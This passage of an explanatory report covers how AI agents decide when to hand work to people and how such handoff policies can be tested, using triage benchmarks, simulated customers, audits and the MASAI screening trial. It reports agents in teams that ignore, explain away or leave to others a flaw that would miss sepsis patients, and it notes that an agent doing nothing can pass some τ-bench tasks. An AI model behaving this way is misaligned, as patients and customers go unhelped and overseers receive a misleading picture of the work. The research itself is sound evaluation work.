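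An agent with other work to do might seem to have less reason to ask early, but the opposite can be true. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the answer is in the records and a single search will settle it. An interruption costs 1, and the person is available half the time. With the other costs unchanged, the model gives these average totals:

| | Search first | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| No other work | 3.10 | 3.30 |
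| One period of other work | 3.60 | 3.55 |

If the agent has nothing else to do, it might as well search, because the search may avoid interrupting the person. If it has other work, searching delays that work, but the agent can continue working while the person answers a question. The saving in this example is tiny, but the chance that the person has to answer rises from 50% to 75%. In a wider set of examples, an extra unit of work increased the expected number of human answers in at least 88% of cases. A manager who judges agents by how rarely they ask could therefore penalise the ones using their time best.

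When several agents have questions for the same person, the best one to answer first can depend on which others are waiting. For example, one agent may have an urgent question whose answer is probably in the records, and another may have a less urgent question whose answer probably isn't. If these are the only two, the person should answer the urgent one first. But if a third agent has a question that only the person can answer, it can be better to start with the less urgent of the first two. The agent with the urgent question will probably find the answer in the records, which leaves the person free to answer the third agent.

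Wang and colleagues propose a policy that estimates how much any two tasks would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, its average cost was within 0.07% of the best possible and 18% to 31% lower than under three simpler rules. Their model assumes that the agent knows the odds and that a successful search always finds the right answer. In HiL-Bench, the GPT models often formed wrong beliefs and carried on. An agent that did this would stop searching too soon and never ask.

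### If nobody replies

An agent can deal with an absent person by asking the kind of question described earlier, with set options, a deadline and a default. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* calls these questions "whispers". The person can answer quickly, and the agent knows how long it may have to wait. CHAP also records a decision to abstain as a separate event, so a reviewer can tell whether an agent declined to decide or timed out.

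The protocol leaves each organisation to choose sensible defaults. Proceeding is a bad default when the agent lacks authority, because silence isn't permission. Claude Code ends the process when its automated check reaches its limit on blocked actions and it can't ask a person. But stopping can also do damage if it leaves a customer database half updated, so an agent should ask before it starts a step that it can't safely abandon.

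### When another agent could act

People are less likely to deal with a problem when others could. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found similar behaviour in teams of AI agents.

In one task, agents built a program to choose which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it couldn't do both. Either a single agent did all the work, or a manager agent divided it among eight coders.

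With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's, by 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only one to five points for two less capable models. Agents in teams tended to stick to their own part of the program. They were less likely than single agents to test the whole program on real data or discover that it would miss patients. When they did discover this, they were less likely to try to fix it. Some left it to another agent, explained it away or ignored it.

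Across all five models, the share of cases caught was 24 points higher for single agents than for teams. The gap shrank to about four points once Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it. This is good evidence that these behaviours matter, but it doesn't prove they caused the gap. The researchers didn't assign the behaviours at random, and the AI model that identified them had access to each program's results.

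Naming one coder as safety lead, responsible for the whole system and able to change any file, raised the share of cases caught by 26 percentage points over the ordinary team. Adding a written safety specification raised the gain to 32 points. The specification alone raised the share by 15 points, apparently by making the agents more cautious, since it didn't make them test more.

Requiring coders to escalate safety concerns to the manager didn't reliably help, and neither did making every coder responsible for safety. An escalation rule doesn't help with a problem nobody has looked for. The manager also had no file-editing tools, so it would normally have had to pass the problem back to a coder.

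The results were weaker in a second task, in which agents built a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation. The gap between teams and single agents was 3 to 17 points, and diffusion of responsibility explained less of it. In both tasks, the scores depended only on the finished program, so an agent would have got no credit for warning a person that the two goals were incompatible.

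## How can a handoff policy be tested?

A team testing a handoff policy has to score both the decision to hand over and the finished work, then follow the case to see whether a person dealt with it. Invented cases take little effort to create and can't hurt anyone, so it makes sense to start with them and move on to real callers later.

### Written cases with agreed answers

Experts can sort written cases into those that need a person and those that don't, and the team can run the whole set after every software update. The set can include rare dangers that might take months to turn up in real calls. But the error rates apply only to the mix of cases the team chose. The main ChatGPT Health results, for example, included only two emergency illnesses.

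*Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a single score can hide. The researchers tested two triage tools with a set of methods they call SAFE-Triage. One was GPT-5.2 with a structured prompt. The other set the urgency with a statistical model and used a language model mainly to write the text. Both tools assigned one of five urgency levels to each of 10,030 visits from a US hospital's emergency records, and the researchers compared these levels with those triage nurses had recorded.

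| | GPT-5.2 tool | Statistical tool |
|---|---|---|
| Same level as the nurse | 57.5% | 42.8% |
| Too low | 13.1% | 29.8% |
| Too high | 29.5% | 27.4% |
| Most urgent patients rated too low | 67.1% | 85.1% |
| Most urgent patients rated at least two levels too low | 1.9% | 45.1% |
| Gave its usual level when the same case was repeated (40 cases) | 85% | 100% |

The GPT-5.2 tool under-triaged 13% of patients overall, but it rated two-thirds of the most urgent patients too low. Both tools also did worse on sudden neurological problems, where they under-triaged 26% and 58% of patients. The statistical tool was perfectly consistent, so it repeatedly misjudged many of the same patients.

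The nurses could see the patients and had readings such as heart rate, which the tools lacked, so some of these errors may have been unavoidable. They still matter, because patients at home usually don't have such readings either. The test also provides almost no evidence on whether the tools can safely tell people to stay at home, because the hospital had admitted every patient and only 43 were in the two least urgent levels.

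OpenAI's HealthBench scores written replies instead of urgency levels. It contains 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for scoring the replies, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026). Physicians sorted its emergency-referral conversations into emergencies, non-emergencies and cases that could be either, depending on facts the user hasn't given. In the uncertain cases, a good reply can ask for those facts or explain when the user should seek emergency care.

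In HealthBench, points earned on one criterion can make up for failing another. If the advice to go to hospital is worth 10 points out of 30, a clear and accurate reply that leaves it out could still score 67%. A team that uses this kind of scoring should report the result for the referral criterion separately.

*Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five models sorted 453 of these conversations into the same three categories. The models called for immediate emergency care in at most six of the 134 non-emergencies, but they recognised only 62% to 86% of the uncertain cases. The test measured only the choice of category, so a model that chose correctly could still write a poor reply.

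### Changing one detail

The team can then change one detail of a case and see whether the decision changes. It should change if a patient reporting indigestion also mentions a numb arm, but not if only the patient's name is different. For a phone system, actors with different accents could read the same script, and the team could count how many reach a person. This would show whether the software fails particular groups, but not how many real callers it fails.

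The team also has to repeat the unchanged case, because a model's answer can vary by chance. The GPT-5.2 tool departed from its usual urgency level in about 15% of repeated runs. Someone who ran each version once might mistake this chance variation for a bias.

You et al. made this comparison with Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of writing an answer. They asked it whether patients had said enough to get a recommendation. Rewording the question changed 15 to 17 of 135 decisions, depending on the answer format, while repeating it exactly changed only one or two. The wording itself therefore affected the decisions, which a company should know before it edits its prompt.

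### Simulated conversations

A second language model can play the customer to test whether a system lets a customer struggle for ten messages before handing over, which a written case can't show. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of this kind, in which an agent handles requests for an online shop or an airline. The agent's instructions are to refuse requests that break the company's policy, and to transfer the customer to a person only if the request is beyond what the agent can do.

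The score depends mainly on whether the company's database is correct at the end of the conversation. This catches an agent that transfers a customer instead of making a change it could have made. But neither a transfer nor a refusal alters the database, so the score can't distinguish between them. In 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks, the correct result is an unchanged database. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) points out that an agent that does nothing passes all of these. An agent could therefore get full marks on a task without helping a customer who needed a person.

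*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added phone support tasks and reported separately on those the agent can't solve and has to transfer. Success in the phone tasks still depends on the final state of the phone and the company's records. Another variant, *MM-tau-p²* (2026), gives an AI judge guidelines for deciding which escalations were necessary, which is closer to what a company needs to know.

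Whether a transfer was necessary can be hard to determine, even with written rules. *XYEval* (2026) describes a τ²-bench conversation in which an angry customer wants to cancel a flight that has already landed and get compensation. The agent refuses, the customer demands a supervisor, and the agent transfers the call. *XYEval* treats the transfer as surrender. But under the original τ-bench policy, a transfer is needed when a customer wants to cancel a trip after flying any part of it. If τ²-bench kept that rule, the agent should have transferred the call immediately instead of refusing first.

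Yao and colleagues also measure consistency as the chance that an agent succeeds in all of several attempts at the same task. In 2024, GPT-4o solved 61% of the shop tasks on average but less than 25% in all eight attempts. Today's models are much better, but the measure is still useful for handoffs. A system that hands off a particular emergency 90% of the time has only a 43% chance of doing so in eight calls out of eight.

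Simulated customers make mistakes. Barres and colleagues found that the simulated customer made errors in 47% of the airline conversations they checked, and in 13% the error made the task impossible. For phone support, the figures were 16% and 6%. Simulated people can also be too easy to deal with. In SAFE-Triage, the patient simulator for the GPT-5.2 tool expressed uncertainty in only 0.8% of its replies, whereas real patients often don't know when a pain began or what their tablets are called.

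*τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) adds emotional customers, but a manual review found that 101 of its 580 tasks needed correcting. A team should therefore read many of its own test conversations before trusting the score. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) calls simulated users unreliable proxies for people.

### Silent running beside staff

In silent running, staff keep answering every call while the software records what it would have done. The team can test the software on real accents, bad lines and muddled stories without any caller depending on it. Because staff deal with every case, the team can also find out what happened to the callers the software would have kept, which avoids much of the selective labels problem.

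Suppose a surgery does this for 10,000 calls, of which 50 turn out to be emergencies. The software gives each call a risk estimate, so the team can use the same data to calculate missed emergencies and unneeded handoffs at any threshold. The last two columns give the total harm if an unneeded handoff counts as 1 and a missed emergency as 100 or 200.

| Hand over above this risk | Missed emergencies | Unneeded handoffs | Harm, miss = 100 | Harm, miss = 200 |
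|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25 | 175 | 2,675 | 5,175 |
| 2% | 16 | 466 | 2,066 | 3,666 |
| 1% | 9 | 959 | 1,859 | 2,759 |
| 0.5% | 2 | 1,952 | 2,152 | 2,352 |

A threshold of 1% does the least harm if a miss is 100 times as bad as an unneeded handoff, and 0.5% does the least if a miss is 200 times as bad. A table like this lets doctors and managers argue openly about how much worse a miss is.

The team should then check its chosen threshold on new calls, because a threshold often does worse on data that wasn't used to choose it. A study by You and colleagues set thresholds at which Jev would ask for more information in at most 10% of the cases where the patient had already said enough. On new cases, the rate was 15% to 16%.

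Silent running can't show how callers would behave with the software, because they are talking to a receptionist. Some would hang up on a machine or tell it less. The receptionist may also ask about chest pain when the software wouldn't have, which makes the software's decision look better than it would be in practice. Staff can also misjudge a case, so it is better to compare the software's decision with what later happened to the patient than with the receptionist's decision.

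### Random audits after launch

Once the software answers calls by itself, the team has to look for missed escalations among the calls it didn't hand over. The simplest way is for a clinician or an experienced worker to check a random sample, including calls where the person hung up. The reviewer may have to ring the caller or look at hospital records, because a polite conversation can end with a wrong answer that neither the caller nor the software detected. If the audit finds an emergency on the same day, somebody can still help.

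Suppose the software keeps 100,000 cases in a month, and 100 of them (0.1%) are missed escalations. A random check of 1,000 cases finds one on average, but has a 37% chance of finding none. Even a check of 3,000 finds none about 5% of the time. So a team that checks 3,000 cases and finds none can conclude only that the rate is probably below 0.1%, which still allows for nearly 100 missed escalations a month.

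Checking a larger share of risky cases finds more missed handoffs for the same work. The team might count a case as risky if its score was just below the threshold, the caller repeated a question or the call ended abruptly. Suppose 5,000 of the 100,000 cases fit that description and contain 80 of the 100 missed handoffs. A random sample of 5,000 cases would contain only about 5.

| Cases the software kept | Number | Missed escalations | Checked | Misses found on average |
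|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 5,000 | 80 | 2,000 | 32 |
| All others | 95,000 | 20 | 1,000 | 0.2 |

The team now finds about 32 misses instead of three, which gives it far more to learn from. To estimate the total, it has to correct for the uneven sampling. It checked two in five of the risky cases, so each miss found there counts as 2.5, while each miss found among the others counts as 95 because it checked only one in 95 of them.

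The estimate of total misses improves much less than the number of misses found. Its standard error, a measure of how far off it is likely to be, falls only from about 57 misses to 45, because finding one miss more or less among the cases not classed as risky changes the estimate by 95. The team still has to check some of those cases to find kinds of mistakes it hadn't thought of and to learn whether its idea of risk is wrong.

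Small groups need extra checks for the same reason. If 2% of callers speak Urdu, a random sample of 3,000 includes about 60 of them. Even if the check finds no misses among those 60, the miss rate for Urdu speakers could still be nearly 5%, about 50 times the overall rate in this example. To find out whether its system works for Urdu speakers, a surgery therefore has to check more of their calls than a random sample would include.

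Some measures don't need a reviewer. The system's logs can show how long each caller waited between asking for a person and reaching one, and whether anybody answered at all. These two measures have to be reported together, because the average wait to reach a person leaves out callers who gave up. If 100 callers ask for a person, 80 reach one in two minutes and 20 give up after ten, the average is two minutes even though a fifth of the callers never reached anyone.

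### A randomised trial with follow-up

Audits count the new system's mistakes but don't show whether the old one made fewer. To compare them, a service can randomly assign people to one system or the other and follow both groups long enough to find the cases each one missed. The best example comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every scan.

Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the MASAI trial in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. Software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each scan that scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan that scored 10. This rule worked as an escalation policy, with a second radiologist as the scarce resource. A computer randomly assigned the women to groups after their scans, and radiologists rolled a die before each session to determine which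 group's scans they would read.

The researchers then waited at least two years to see which cancers screening had missed. Doctors call these interval cancers because they come to light between screenings. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, and *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) gives the number of cancers found at screening and the workload.

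| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Scan readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Calculating the fourth row required the follow-up. The interval rates correspond to about 82 missed cancers with AI and 93 without, so screening caught 338 of about 420 cancers in the AI group.

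The trial's main aim was to show that AI didn't make screening much worse. Before it began, the researchers decided to accept at most 20% more interval cancers. There were 12% fewer with AI, and the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. AI therefore stayed within the limit, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings, but the trial didn't prove that AI reduces interval cancers.

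The rise in the share of cancers caught may also overstate the benefit to patients. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers might otherwise have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. Finding a harmless cancer raises the share caught without helping the patient.

In MASAI, the software also marked suspicious areas on some scans, and the radiologists could see its scores, so the trial can't show how much of the benefit came from choosing which scans got a second reader. More importantly for AI receptionists and chatbots, at least one radiologist read every scan, so the trial doesn't support letting software close cases that no person sees.

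Other services could still copy MASAI's design. A health service could assign surgeries at random to use an AI receptionist or not, then check hospital records for emergencies among all their patients who rang. Assigning whole surgeries would be better than assigning callers, because callers in both groups would otherwise wait for the same receptionists. The trial would have to be large. MASAI needed about 100,000 women to rule out a 20% rise in an outcome that affects fewer than two in 1,000, and missed emergencies may be just as rare. The new trial would also have to record callers' language and ethnic group. MASAI didn't collect data on race or ethnicity, so it can't show whether its policy worked equally well for everyone.

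A trial this long needs a safety check partway through. After 80,000 women had joined, the researchers checked whether AI-supported screening was finding more than three cancers per 1,000 women. It was finding 6.1, so the trial continued.

### Testing the person who takes over

Even a correct escalation fails if the next person misunderstands the case. A product can pass on a summary without anyone checking that the person understood it. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* requires the recipient to accept a shift handoff, which includes the current status, the next action and anything blocking it. Acceptance shows who is responsible, but a busy worker can click "accept" without reading the handoff. In *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026) argue that accepting an AI's output and understanding it need separate evidence. They propose a "tested handover" as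 one way to provide that evidence, but the paper illustrates its ideas with hypothetical cases and doesn't measure whether they work.

High ratings for a summary aren't enough either. In SAFE-Triage, two clinicians rated the GPT-5.2 tool's summaries 5.93 out of 6 for completeness, but rated the tool 5.18 for asking enough questions. A summary can include everything the patient said and still lack an important fact because the software never asked about it. The researchers didn't test whether a doctor who relied on the summary would make the right decision.

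*Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) tests the receiving side of a handoff between AI models, checking whether the receiving model's next actions are consistent with the work and decisions it has inherited. A company could test its staff in the same way, using invented cases. After reading the handoff summary, the worker would say what the customer wants, what the chatbot has already tried and what to do next. The company could leave an important detail, such as an allergy, out of some summaries to see whether the worker notices and asks about it.

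The best evidence that better handoffs prevent harm comes from hospitals, where preventable adverse events fell by 30% after they introduced the I-PASS programme. The final "S" stands for "synthesis by receiver", which means the doctor taking over repeats the main points back. The study compared the hospitals before and after the change, so something else may have caused part of the fall. But it measured harm to patients, which is a much better test than asking doctors whether they liked the change.

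A customer service company could test the effect of repeating the problem back on its own. It could ask workers to begin a random half of handoffs by repeating the problem back to the customer, then compare how often workers made mistakes in each half and how many customers had to get in touch again. If repeating the problem takes 20 seconds, doing it in 1,000 handoffs takes about five and a half hours of staff time, so the company would also learn whether the improvement was worth the longer queue.
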